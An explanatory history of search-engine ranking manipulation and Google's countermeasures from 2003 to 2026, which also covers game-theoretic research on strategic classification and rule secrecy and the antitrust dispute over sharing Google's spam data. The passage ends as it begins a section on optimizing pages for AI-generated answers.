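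Official hints about ranking came from Google staff who knew how it worked. Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) announced 52 changes for April of that year alone. In *Site feedback for 4-5 sites*, Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, reviewed a handful of sites that had lost rank and apologized that he couldn't do this for everyone. Such hints are good evidence about the direction of a change, but Google chose what to reveal and seldom said how much weight each ranking factor carried.

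Patents give more technical detail. One by the engineer Navneet Panda, which Google filed in September 2012, describes adjusting a site's ranking based on the ratio of links to the site to searches for its brand. A patent shows that a company thought a method worth protecting, but not that the company uses it. This one also became public only in 2014, more than a year after Google filed it. Leaks and court-ordered disclosure have since given outsiders a fuller view.

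### Florida, 2003

On November 16, 2003, Google made a ranking change that practitioners named Florida, in the style of a hurricane. Many sites lost high positions for commercial searches. In an example from Search Engine Watch's *Google Dance Syndrome Strikes Again* (2003), the results for "laptop rentals" went from mostly rental businesses to mostly university pages about laptop programs for students.

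Daniel Brandt, who ran the site Google Watch, found that excluding a nonsense word from a Google search, as in "laptop rentals -dhdhdhdhdh", seemed to bring back the old ranking. No page contained the word, so excluding it should not have changed the results. Hundreds and perhaps thousands of site owners tried it, and Brandt built a tool, Scroogle, that listed the pages missing from the new top 100 for any search. A forum member suggested running every likely pair of search words with and without the nonsense word to compile a list of "sensitive" words to avoid.

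Even though practitioners could now compare the old and new rankings for the same search at the same moment, they couldn't agree on what had caused the change. A popular theory was that Google was filtering valuable searches so that businesses would buy ads. Google denied this, and some advertisers had lost their free rankings while some sites that had never advertised kept theirs. Danny Sullivan, Search Engine Watch's editor, thought Google was running two different ranking systems rather than one system with a filter. Search Engine Journal's *Google Florida*, a later history, argues that the change was an early use of statistics to detect unnatural linking, and adds that Google never disclosed what the change was.

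Keyword stuffing is one candidate for the tactic that Google's Florida update hit, but this is partly a guess. In the forum thread *Update Florida*, LaBonne (2003) blamed "lazy keyword stuffing" for the loss of a small business's home page from the results, and said that without a listing there would be no money for food. Google published no figure for the update's reach. One practitioner later told Search Engine Journal, from memory, that it had replaced something like 90% of the top 100 results.

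Florida also hurt sites that had done nothing wrong. According to Search Engine Journal, it put many small retailers out of business just before Christmas, and Cutts collected examples of innocent sites from consultants until rankings settled in January or February. StepForth, an SEO firm, quoted an apology by the Google scientist Craig Nevill-Manning at a conference: "We're aware that changes in the algorithm affect people's livelihoods." Many of the missing sites returned to the results but ranked lower than before.

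Complaints from site owners are weak evidence of whether searchers were worse off. Search Engine Watch's *Florida Google Dance Resources* (2003) reports that an earlier change, in autumn 2002, caused a huge outcry on SEO forums. Sullivan received one complaint about it from a reader, who owned a site. Search Engine Roundtable's *Forbes Quotes Google's Rosing on Florida Update* credits Florida with removing many spam sites but notes that some searches now gave irrelevant results.

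Practitioners responded by "de-optimizing". One forum post recommended replacing some uses of "Florida web designer" with phrases such as "web site designer in florida", so that the exact search phrase appeared less often. Others began to worry whether a site's links looked natural. Both responses made optimization harder to detect without making pages more useful.

### How the trade became respectable

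During the 2000s the trade divided into "white hat" work, which search companies permit, and "black hat" work, which they forbid. In 2003, the WebmasterWorld forum had members of both kinds, while the High Rankings forum was mostly white hat. Google published guidelines and gave site owners free tools that showed how its crawler handled their pages. It also sent staff to the trade's conferences. At PubCon in New Orleans in 2005, ten Google engineers took part in a session and then talked with practitioners one to one.

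Google also learned from these contacts. During a ranking update in 2005, Cutts asked people to mark their complaints with the word "jagger1" so that Google could find them. Commenters on Cutts's *Update Jagger* reported spam pages that had risen above their own. One worried that sites copying his content might someday make his own site look like the duplicate. Through such reports, thousands of people helped Google find spam without pay, though most were reporting their competitors.

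Penalties gave clients a reason to care about an agency's methods. In February 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its results for using doorway pages, which are built to rank for certain searches and then send visitors elsewhere. BMW apologized, fixed the pages and returned to the results. Google also banned an agency called Traffic Power, along with some of its clients. By 2012 Google was openly praising white hat SEO. Its *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) credits white hat SEO with making sites faster, easier to use and easier to crawl, which helps Google as well as the client.

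SEO practitioners also used permitted tools to game rankings. In 2005 Google introduced "nofollow", a tag that site owners could put on links they didn't vouch for, such as those in blog comments. Practitioners used it to steer PageRank within their own sites. If a page had ten links and five carried the tag, each of the other five passed on a fifth of the page's PageRank instead of a tenth. In 2009 Google disclosed that it had changed the calculation so that each untagged link passed on only a tenth and the tagged links' share was lost. Some practitioners then hid the unwanted links in JavaScript, which again left more PageRank for the other links.

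### J.C. Penney and Panda, 2011

In February 2011 David Segal of the New York Times reported that the department store J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google for searches as broad as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". The newspaper asked Doug Pierce, an SEO specialist, to find out why. He found more than 2,000 pages that linked phrases such as "evening dresses" to Penney's site, many of them on sites about unrelated subjects such as dogs, snoring and bathroom tiles. Google then demoted Penney by hand. Across 59 searches, the store's average position fell from 1.3 on February 1 to 52 on February 10.

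Penney said it had neither authorized the links nor known about them, and it dismissed its SEO agency. One outsider with a database of links found the scheme after it had run through the Christmas season, which shows how poorly Google's automatic detection handled links on other people's sites. The case also shows why a client might prefer to leave link building to an intermediary, since Penney got months of free traffic and could blame someone else when the scheme came to light.

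Less than two weeks after Segal's article, Google announced a change aimed at content farms, which used a different tactic. They studied what people searched for and ordered a cheap article for each phrase. Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) names eHow as an example. Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011) reports that eHow's owner, Demand Media, produced thousands of articles a day. These pages matched the search without needing hidden words or link farms, but they offered little else.

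The change, known as Panda, noticeably affected 11.8% of US queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). Google compared the results with independent data from a browser extension it had recently released, which let people block sites from their search results. Panda had demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. This is fair evidence that Panda demoted sites people disliked, but it doesn't show how many sites people liked were also demoted. The data also came only from people who had installed the extension in its first week or so.

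In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language users worldwide and began using data on blocked sites in its ranking in high-confidence cases. This affected roughly another 2% of US queries. Because blocking a site could now lower its rank, the blocking data was no longer an independent check on the ranking, and a firm had a reason to block its client's competitors. In August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that Panda affected 6% to 9% of queries in most other languages.

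Panda rated whole sites or large sections of them, so good pages could fall in the rankings because of weak ones on the same site. Site owners complained that copies of their articles on other sites now ranked above the originals, and Google publicly asked for examples. Cutts said in 2016 that Panda had also cut Google's revenue from some partners, by enough that the company mentioned it on an earnings call. Practitioners told clients to delete thin pages and write longer ones. Longer articles were sometimes better, but writers could also add length without improving quality.

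### Penguin and the use of links as weapons

On April 24, 2012, Google announced a change, later called Penguin, that targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes. One example in the announcement was a page of "spun" text, which software had reworded until it made no sense, with unrelated links scattered through it. Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012) observes that, in practice, Penguin mostly hit sites with too many poor links pointing to them.

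Google gave figures for many of these releases:

| Change | Date | Share of queries noticeably affected |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, US | February 2011 | 11.8% |
| Panda, other languages | August 2011 | 6% to 9% for most |
| Penguin | April 2012 | 3.1% in English, 5% in Polish |
| Penguin, later release | October 2012 | 0.3% in English |
| Penguin, later release | May 2013 | 2.3% in English |

Google said the Polish figure was higher because there was more spam in that language. The figures measure visible changes in results, not the number of sites that fell or whether the new results were better. When asked what "noticeable" meant, Cutts said that replacing the tenth-place result might not count, while a change in the top five was more likely to. A shop that depended on a few searches could lose all its traffic without affecting any of these percentages.

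Penguin also made links useful for attacking competitors. If Google lowers a site's rank for having bad links, a business can hurt a rival by buying spam links to the rival's site, which cost the same as links to its own. This practice is known as negative SEO. Google can avoid this by ignoring bad links instead of penalizing sites for them, but then a site that buys links risks only the purchase price and has little reason not to try. Any penalty strong enough to deter buyers can also hurt a victim, unless Google can tell who paid for the links.

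Google first responded in October 2012 with a tool that let site owners list links for it to disregard. Innocent owners now had to inspect links they had never asked for, and agencies began to sell that inspection as a service. Recovery could be slow because Penguin's effects changed only when Google refreshed it, and almost two years passed between the October 2014 release and the next one, in September 2016. An owner who cleaned up their links in November 2014 couldn't know until then whether the work had been enough.

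The 2016 version of Google's Penguin algorithm ran continuously and ignored bad links rather than demoting the whole site they pointed to, although Google's staff could still impose penalties by hand. This made negative SEO, the practice of pointing bad links at a rival's site to get it penalized, much less likely to work. Nobody has a reliable count of how often it had worked before, partly because site owners who have bought bad links have an incentive to blame a rival.

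Link sellers turned to private blog networks. A seller buys lapsed web addresses that still have links from reputable sites, puts new blogs on them, and links from the blogs to clients. Because of the existing links, the blogs start with a reputation that the pages of an ordinary link farm lack. Starting in 2014, Google removed many of these networks from its index.

### A year of product reviews, 2022 to 2023

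By the early 2020s, many people were complaining that Google's results had become worse. Bevendorff and colleagues tested this complaint on product reviews, where the incentive to game rankings is strong. Review sites often carry affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader clicks through or buys. Such a site's income depends on how many people visit, so ranking first may earn it more than testing the products would.

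The researchers combined two lists of product categories into 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a private front end to Google. They first did this in August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from late October until September 2023, collecting 6.6 million results across the three engines. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that uses BM25 to rank a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

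| | Google, via Startpage | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Results that looked like reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Spam among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Across the collection, only 2.35% of pages had affiliate links. On Google and Bing, pages nearer the top had more of them, with a correlation of −0.99 between position and the average number of links. Higher-ranked pages were also longer and more repetitive. Of the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results, the researchers classed 14 as magazines, 14 as shops, 7 as review farms, 5 as social media, 4 as spam and 1 as a dedicated site with authentic tests.

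The comparison with the wider web overstates the problem, because most web pages aren't reviews and have little reason to carry affiliate links. ChatNoir is a fairer baseline, but it also returned fewer reviews. Dividing the first row of the table by the second gives 0.46 affiliate pages per review for ChatNoir, 0.54 for Google and 0.71 for Bing. These ratios are rough, because some affiliate pages aren't reviews, but they suggest that much of Google's excess over the baseline comes from finding reviews more effectively, which explains less of Bing's excess. The abstract's claim that the majority of search results contain affiliate marketing also doesn't match the paper's counts.

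Google made eleven substantial updates during the study, and spam sites often vanished from the results within two weeks of one. The updates of August and September 2022 had the largest effect, and the number of affiliate links fell sharply on the pages that had the most. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered, and some sites, such as findthisbest.com, disappeared and came back. The vocabulary of the results grew steadily more repetitive on all the engines, even as the worst affiliate spam declined.

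Bing's results improved most. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links that only one page in twenty exceeded (the 95th percentile) fell by almost 70%. Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to Bing's own changes or Google's updates. The second explanation is plausible because a spammer who loses traffic from Google may close the site.

Google replied, correctly, that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and didn't reflect the quality of search across billions of daily queries. It also correctly noted that the study had found improvement over the year and had rated Google above its competitors. Affiliate sites concentrate on searches that start with "best", so the results can't be used to judge searches for train times or symptoms. Affiliate links are also a poor proxy for low quality, since careful testers use them too. And one year is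 a short time for telling a cycle from a trend. In the last two collections, the association between rank and affiliate content on Google had weakened noticeably, but the study ended too early to tell whether that lasted.

The evidence for temporary effects is stronger than the evidence for decline. It comes from following the same searches through several updates, so differences between reviews and other pages can't explain it.

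### The 2024 policies

In March 2024 Google announced three new spam policies, and Bevendorff and colleagues had already found examples of the practices they covered. The policy on scaled content abuse forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI write them. Earlier rules had concentrated on automatically generated text, which was becoming hard to distinguish from other text. The policy on expired domains covers people who buy an old site for its reputation and fill it with poor content. Bevendorff and colleagues had found spam on socialmoms.com and distrotest.net, which they thought had probably changed owners or been hijacked.

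The third policy, on site reputation abuse, concerns established sites that rent out space. A newspaper might let an outside company run a coupon section under its web address, and the coupon pages then rank higher because of the newspaper's reputation. Google gave sites until May 2024 to stop. In November it tightened the rule to apply even when the publisher supervised the outside company's work.

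Google had expected these policies and its related ranking changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and in April 2024 it reported a reduction of 45%. This is the main later measurement of the problem, but Google did not publish its method, so outsiders can't check how it identified such content. The figure also can't be compared with those for Panda and Penguin, because those are counts of queries whose results visibly changed, for better or worse.

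HouseFresh, a small publisher that buys and tests air purifiers, reported losing most of its Google traffic during the ranking changes of 2023 and 2024, while large magazines ranked well with recommendations that it considered superficial. Its account doesn't show whether the new policies or the general updates around them caused the loss, and HouseFresh is not a neutral judge because it lost rank. But its complaint is consistent with the researchers' finding that in 2022 and 2023, magazines were the most common type of site to enter Google's top 30 for the first time.

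Large publishers also objected to the policies. Some had earned substantial income from coupon and review sections run by partners, and argued that Google was punishing a legitimate way to fund journalism. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the reputation policy treated publishers unfairly. Some sellers had already moved to Reddit, whose threads had risen steeply in Google's results since 2023, and were posing as ordinary users to recommend products.

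## Models of gaming and the value of secrecy, 2004 to 2026

Search companies and credit bureaus learned about gaming mostly from experience. Since 2004, computer scientists have also studied it as a game between an operator who chooses a rule and people who respond to it. With these simple models, they can calculate who is harmed when gaming gets easier and when an operator gains by hiding its rule.

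### Spam filters and unread books

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled a spammer trying to get past an email filter and named web search as a similar arms race. Their filter gives each word a number that reflects how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary email, adds up the numbers, and blocks any email whose total is above a cutoff. Suppose an email's total is 3 above the cutoff. Misspelling a drug's name would lower the total by 2 and cost the spammer 0.3 in lost sales, while adding the word "meeting" would lower it by 1 and cost 0.1. The spammer makes both changes if getting through is worth more than 0.4.

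A filter designer who knows these costs can work out which spam would be altered to look like a given innocent email, and adjust the filter accordingly. In tests on real spam, the adjusted filter sometimes worked far better than an ordinary one. But Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows everything about the other, which they admitted was unlikely, and that only spammers alter their emails.

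In most scoring systems, honest people have reasons to alter things too. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to select pupils, parents would soon buy many books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, the operator publishes a rule that everyone sees, and each person changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The operator anticipates this and picks the rule that will be most accurate after people have made their changes. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds.

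Hardt and colleagues give the operator an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when the cost of a change is the value of the new state minus the value of the old one, as with the price of fifty more books. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. In their test on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and they had estimated the spammers' costs badly.

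### What an intermediary does to a threshold

Suppose a college wants every applicant whose true score is at least 60. Admission is worth 1 to an applicant, and tutoring that teaches only test tricks costs 0.1 per extra point. Anyone up to 10 points short of the threshold will pay to reach it. If the college publishes a threshold of 60, it admits everyone from 50 up. If it publishes 70, the tutoring is just worth the price for applicants at 60 but not for those at 59, so the college admits exactly the people it wants. But qualified applicants between 60 and 70 have to buy tutoring to get a place they already deserve.

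Now a tutoring firm opens that halves the cost per point to 0.05 and charges a fee of 0.2. Its clients can gain (1 − 0.2) / 0.05 = 16 points before the cost exceeds the value of admission. Applicants less than 4 points short still do better on their own, since the fee exceeds the saving. The table lists the lowest true score that gets an applicant in.

| Published threshold | Client of the firm | Applicant who games alone | Applicant who doesn't game |
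|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 44 | 50 | 60 |
| 70 | 54 | 60 | 70 |
| 76 | 60 | 66 | 76 |

At a threshold of 70, the college now admits unqualified clients who score between 54 and 60. It can keep them out by raising the threshold to 76. But then it rejects qualified applicants between 60 and 66 who game without the firm's help, as well as everyone below 76 who doesn't game.

The college's best choice depends on the adoption share, the fraction of competitors who use the same technique. Call this share p, and suppose that applicants are spread evenly over the scores and that everyone who doesn't use the firm games alone. At a threshold t between 70 and 76, the college's mistakes are proportional to

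p(76 − t) + (1 − p)(t − 70).

The first term counts unqualified clients who get in, and the second counts qualified applicants who don't. The college makes the fewest mistakes by staying at 70 if fewer than half of applicants use the firm, and by moving all the way to 76 if more than half do.

Raising the threshold to 76 also hurts the firm's own clients. Before the firm existed, an applicant with a true score of 66 needed 4 points and paid 0.4. Now the same applicant needs 10 points and pays the firm 0.7 in total, or would pay 1.0 without the firm. Unqualified applicants no longer get in, so every client is now a qualified applicant who needs the firm because the college raised its threshold in response to it.

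Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove a general version of this result. They divide people into a group that can easily change its features and a group that can't, and require the operator to use one rule for both. The best rule wrongly accepts only members of the first group and wrongly rejects only members of the second, however the operator weights the two kinds of mistake. Their example is the SAT, a US college admissions test, for which richer families can more easily afford preparation. In their model, "cost" also includes time, knowledge and how much a given expense hurts, so the second group need not be poor.

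Which group bears the errors also depends on how the cost of gaming rises with each point gained. Hu and colleagues consider two groups of equal size with evenly spread scores, where one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. If each additional point costs more than the last, the operator makes the fewest mistakes with the strictest sensible threshold, which classifies everyone in the advantaged group correctly, so all the errors fall on the other group. Test tricks probably follow this cost pattern, because tutors teach the easiest ones first.

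Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group leaves both groups worse off. The operator responds to the subsidy by raising the threshold, and the extra effort needed to meet it outweighs the help. Only the operator gains, through better accuracy. In many of these cases, all the parties, including the operator, would have preferred that nobody could game the system.

An operator can also reduce gaming by giving the data less weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) assumes that people raise their measured score by their gaming ability multiplied by the weight the operator puts on the score. Suppose natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated and both have a standard deviation of 10. Gaming then accounts for half the variance in measured scores at a weight of 1, but only a fifth at a weight of 0.5, so the scores are more informative even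 though the operator relies on them less. FICO made a similar choice when it gave authorized-user accounts less weight. But the operator must stick to the lower weight, which is hard once the data look cleaner and a higher weight would improve current decisions.

### When people have to guess the rule

All these models assume that everyone knows the rule. Hardt and colleagues defended the assumption by calling secrecy "not a robust solution", since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from results. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* had already given efficient methods for inferring enough about a spam filter to beat it, provided that the filter adds up its evidence in a weighted sum. Roughly, the attacker takes one email that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter's decision changes, and then tests other words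 from that point.

Most people can't probe so thoroughly, and their mistakes can hurt the operator as well as themselves. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies an operator that designs its rule to withstand gaming by people who know it, then keeps the rule secret. The paper defines the price of opacity as the operator's error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one.

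Before the tutoring firm opens, the college's threshold is 70. If applicants believe it is 68, those between 58 and 68 raise their scores to 68, and those between 68 and 70 do nothing. The college rejects all of them, including every qualified applicant below 70. If applicants believe the threshold is 72, those from 62 up get in, and only the qualified applicants between 60 and 62 give up. Guessing two points too low excludes five times as many qualified people as guessing two points too high. The college's error rate also rises, because it was counting on qualified applicants to make the effort.

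Ghalme and colleagues simulated the effects of secrecy using artificial data and 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a lending website. With the artificial data, secrecy added about 50 percentage points to the error rate when people learned from a few examples. It still added about 30 points when each person had a hundred examples, although their guesses at the rule were by then nearly right. With the loan data, secrecy added about 9 points when applicants saw few examples and about 4 points when each saw 4,096. When applicants saw few examples, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants whom it would have approved if published.

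Because Prosper has a social network, the researchers could also simulate what each user would learn from friends' applications. One user would have gotten a loan if she had left her application unchanged, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She drew the wrong lesson from them, changed her application and was rejected. These responses were simulated, and "qualified" meant that a user had a good risk score from Prosper, not that she had repaid a loan. The price of opacity can also be negative, because people's wrong guesses sometimes cancel the operator's mistakes.

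Learning from friends can also spread the harm unevenly. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) show in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* that when groups learn a hidden rule from their own members, a rule chosen to raise overall welfare can make the true quality of some groups worse. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) show in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* that when people take a vague hint about the rule at face value, those who can change their features most easily may suffer most, contrary to the usual pattern. This is presumably because they act on the error more than others do. The gap between groups stays within limits if people allow for the hint's vagueness.

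Such caution can also make secrecy work. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people weigh all the rules they think possible, and lets the operator narrow the possibilities with a truthful hint. Suppose that applicants know only that the college's threshold is between 55 and 70 and think every value equally likely. Each extra point raises their chance of admission by 1/15, or about 0.067, but costs 0.1, so nobody buys tutoring. The college can then set the threshold at 60 and admit exactly the qualified applicants at no cost to them, which is better for them than a published threshold of 70.

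An intermediary can destroy this arrangement. If the tutoring firm works out that the threshold is 60, clients with true scores as low as 44 can get in. The lenient threshold that secrecy made possible now admits more unqualified clients than a stricter one would. The college would then be safer with a published threshold of 76, which keeps them all out.

Cohen and colleagues found that the best hint can fall between full disclosure and silence. A technology company might tell job candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees, which helps good programmers prepare but may not be enough for a weak one to pass. Calculating the best hint is intractable in general, but the researchers solved the problem for cases where people consider every rule in a range equally likely.

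### Pooling results and moving faster

People who each know too little to work out a hidden rule can pool their information. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a campaign to reconstruct the secret score of SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. Two German civil society groups, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation, started it in 2018 and asked people to request their credit records and donate them. A few thousand did. The donors were not representative of the public, and the campaign did not recover the formula, but it gave journalists material for criticizing the score.

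*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) provides a theory of such efforts. Members of a group pool their data to estimate which changes would best influence a platform and how likely the group is to succeed. In experiments, the group's success depended on its absolute size as well as its share of the platform's users, because a larger group can make better estimates. OpenSCHUFA had to recruit strangers to get its data, whereas a credit repair firm already receives its clients' reports every month.

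Hiding the rule also makes it harder for the operator to learn. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider an operator that changes its rule over time while people respond to a weighted average of its past rules, as students do when they look up earlier years' cutoffs. People who know the current rule and can't meet it have no reason to change anything, so the operator sees them as they are. But if they rely on past rules, they may change anyway, and the operator can't tell what they were like before.

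In the worst case, this multiplies the operator's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) or by the number of different starting points that can be made to look the same. Here γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly people forget old rules, so the first factor is 10 when γ is 0.9. These results cover the hardest possible sequences of people, so they show that secrecy can backfire badly, but not that it usually does.

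Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, drop the assumption that people respond to a new rule at once. In their model, the side that adapts more slowly is the leader, because it commits to a move and the faster side responds. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers tailor their emails to it, so the operator has to choose a filter that will still work after they adapt. If the operator retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to choose emails that will do well after the filter has adjusted.

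Ride-hailing drivers have sometimes taken the lead in this way by logging off together, waiting for the pricing system to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and logging back on. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, a standard type of prediction model, both sides prefer the outcome in which the scored parties lead. That result assumes that gaming doesn't change who is qualified, and that the operator can tell how fast people adapt and choose its own pace accordingly. Google moved closer to the role of follower in 2016, when it made Penguin run continuously.

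### The firm missing from the models

No published model appears to include a paid firm that learns a hidden rule from many clients' results and sells what it learns, though some come close. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) examines many people or software agents taking advice from a few language models. The advice links their choices, so the real game is between the companies that provide it. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) had three OpenAI models advise people who didn't know the rule on how to divide their effort among features, such as those that predict income. In both papers, people share a source of advice that does not learn by comparing their results.

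Economists have modeled fee-charging intermediaries, but mostly honest ones. In *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), a seller pays a firm for evidence of an asset's value and can show that evidence to buyers. The firm can keep much of the gain from trade by making its evidence imprecise and choosing its fees well. An SEO agency's client, by contrast, wants a better ranking whether or not the page deserves one.

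Most of the models also let the operator accept any number of people, whereas only one page can come first in a search. In the model from *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024), one person's gaming can affect another's outcome, but everyone knows the rule and acts alone.

Adding the missing intermediary to these models would probably change their findings on secrecy. In the Prosper simulations, an applicant with 4,096 examples did much better than one with a handful, and an agency with thousands of clients has that much data. Its clients would make fewer wrong guesses, so opacity would harm them less. It would also harm the operator less if the operator had designed its rule for informed gaming. People who don't pay would still have to guess. The agency would also let scored parties respond to changes faster, so an operator would have to move faster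 to remain the follower.

### The legal dispute over disclosure

Legal scholars have argued about whether publishing a rule invites gaming. Cofone and Strandburg think the danger is exaggerated. They argue that disclosure causes harmful gaming only if the proxy a rule uses is loosely tied to what the operator cares about, people can easily alter it, and altering it leads to wrong decisions. For example, a person who pays every bill on time because the lender rewards it has become a better borrower. Operators can also publish part of a rule, so a risk in one part does not justify hiding all of it.

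Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), give more weight to how people respond to a rule, how the operator responds to them, and how laws that require or forbid disclosure affect both. An operator that must reveal a rule may switch to features that people can't change, which makes gaming harder but also leaves a rejected person with no way to improve. Gaming can also shift benefits to those with the means to do it. Bambauer and Zarsky treat the loss of accuracy and fairness from gaming as a real drawback of openness, but they don't conclude that rules should always stay secret.

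Credit repair supports part of each argument. A borrower can't create an old account with a spotless record, so the age of an account seems to pass Cofone and Strandburg's test of being hard to alter. But companies sold borrowers places on strangers' old accounts. How easily people can alter a feature therefore depends on whether anyone sells the alteration, and an operator that considers only what one person could do alone will underestimate how easily people can alter it. Secrecy didn't stop the sellers either, because they only needed to know that a long, clean record raises a score.

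### The search leak of 2024

In May 2024 two SEO specialists, Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Mike King of iPullRank, published analyses of Google's leaked engineering documentation. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned that they were incomplete and out of context. The attributes they listed included data on clicks, though Google's staff had often played down the role of clicks in ranking in public statements.

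*February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) is a Department of Justice exhibit from the antitrust case against Google. It records Kim telling Google's lawyers and an expert witness that engineers pass most ranking signals through a curve and choose the threshold at which each signal starts to matter. They usually fit the curve to data such as page content, clicks and ratings by human reviewers. The leaked documents didn't reveal these curves or thresholds.

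Such a gap matters a lot to an agency. Suppose that links to a page make little difference until there are 50 of them and add almost nothing after 80. An agency that knows only that links count might buy 30 and gain little, or buy 300 and waste most of the money. It still has to test different numbers of links to find the useful range. Agencies learned from the leak which features were worth testing, and they gained something to show clients. Nobody appears to have measured whether spam increased afterwards, so the leak is weak evidence for or against Google's fears.

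Kim thought the documents alone were not enough to work out the ranking, but that data on searches and clicks probably would be. Google's score for the quality of a site, for example, mostly stays the same from one search to the next, so someone with that data could estimate it easily. Google's search executive Pandu Nayak went further in the Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). He estimated that a competitor could approximate certain signals from even a few hundred searches and their results, and could use modern machine learning to come close to Google's ranking without seeing the signals.

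Both men were helping Google argue against sharing its data, so they had reason to make copying sound easy. But if Nayak was right, keeping the rules secret protects less than Google suggests, because rank trackers already collect far more than a few hundred public results pages. Blocking automated queries would then matter at least as much as keeping ranking signals secret.

### Google's spam scores in court

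The antitrust case has raised the question of disclosure more directly. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he decided on remedies. One requires Google to give qualified competitors some of its data. As Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) lists them, the data include an identifier and web address for every page in Google's index, along with

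- when Google first saw the page
- when it last crawled the page
- the page's spam score
- a flag for the type of device

Google must also share the user data behind two of its ranking models. For one, called Glue, the data covers 13 months of searches, including the results shown and what people clicked or hovered over.

Mehta wanted to give rivals some of the data that Google had gained through its illegal conduct without handing them its ranking technology. The list for each page therefore contains no quality score and none of the curves that Kim described. Rivals must also meet security standards before they receive anything.

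In January 2026 Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, swore an affidavit against the data-sharing requirements. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity," she wrote, adding that spam-fighting signals lose their value once outsiders know them. She was concerned that the data would leak from a competitor. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate sites and fill them with spam, and they could use a list of spam scores to find the sites Google trusted most.

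This specific danger is plausible. A spam score is Google's current rating of a particular page, so a spammer who had the list could choose targets without learning how Google calculates the scores. Sellers of private blog networks could use the scores to avoid much of their work. The broader claim that outside knowledge eliminates a signal's value is harder to accept. Google has published its rules against link schemes and hidden text for years and still enforces them, and link spam remains costly to build even for people who know exactly what Google looks for. Google could also recalculate its scores after a leak, though it would take time to find the sites that spammers had already bought.

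Reid was also defending a commercial interest. Google argued in the same filing that the data would give competitors an unfair advantage and reveal which pages it considers important. A court can reduce the risk of a leak by limiting who receives the data and how they store it, but those objections would remain even if no spammer ever saw the scores.

The Justice Department and the states, opposing Google, argue that the remedies are too weak. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), they asked the appeals court in July 2026 to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the part of the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. These payments matter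 more to the enforcers' appeal than spam does.

Google wants the whole verdict reversed. In its October brief, it argues that it won its position by competing on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has also complained to the trial court that the enforcers are demanding more than the remedies order requires. The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so the appeals court has yet to decide whether the data-sharing order will stand.

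## Experiments on optimizing pages for AI answers, 2023 to 2026

A page has to pass several hidden scoring systems in a row to appear in an AI answer, and an edit that helps with one can hurt with another. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether rewriting a page makes AI systems use it more. The first tests showed large effects but skipped most of those scoring systems.

### From web page to answer

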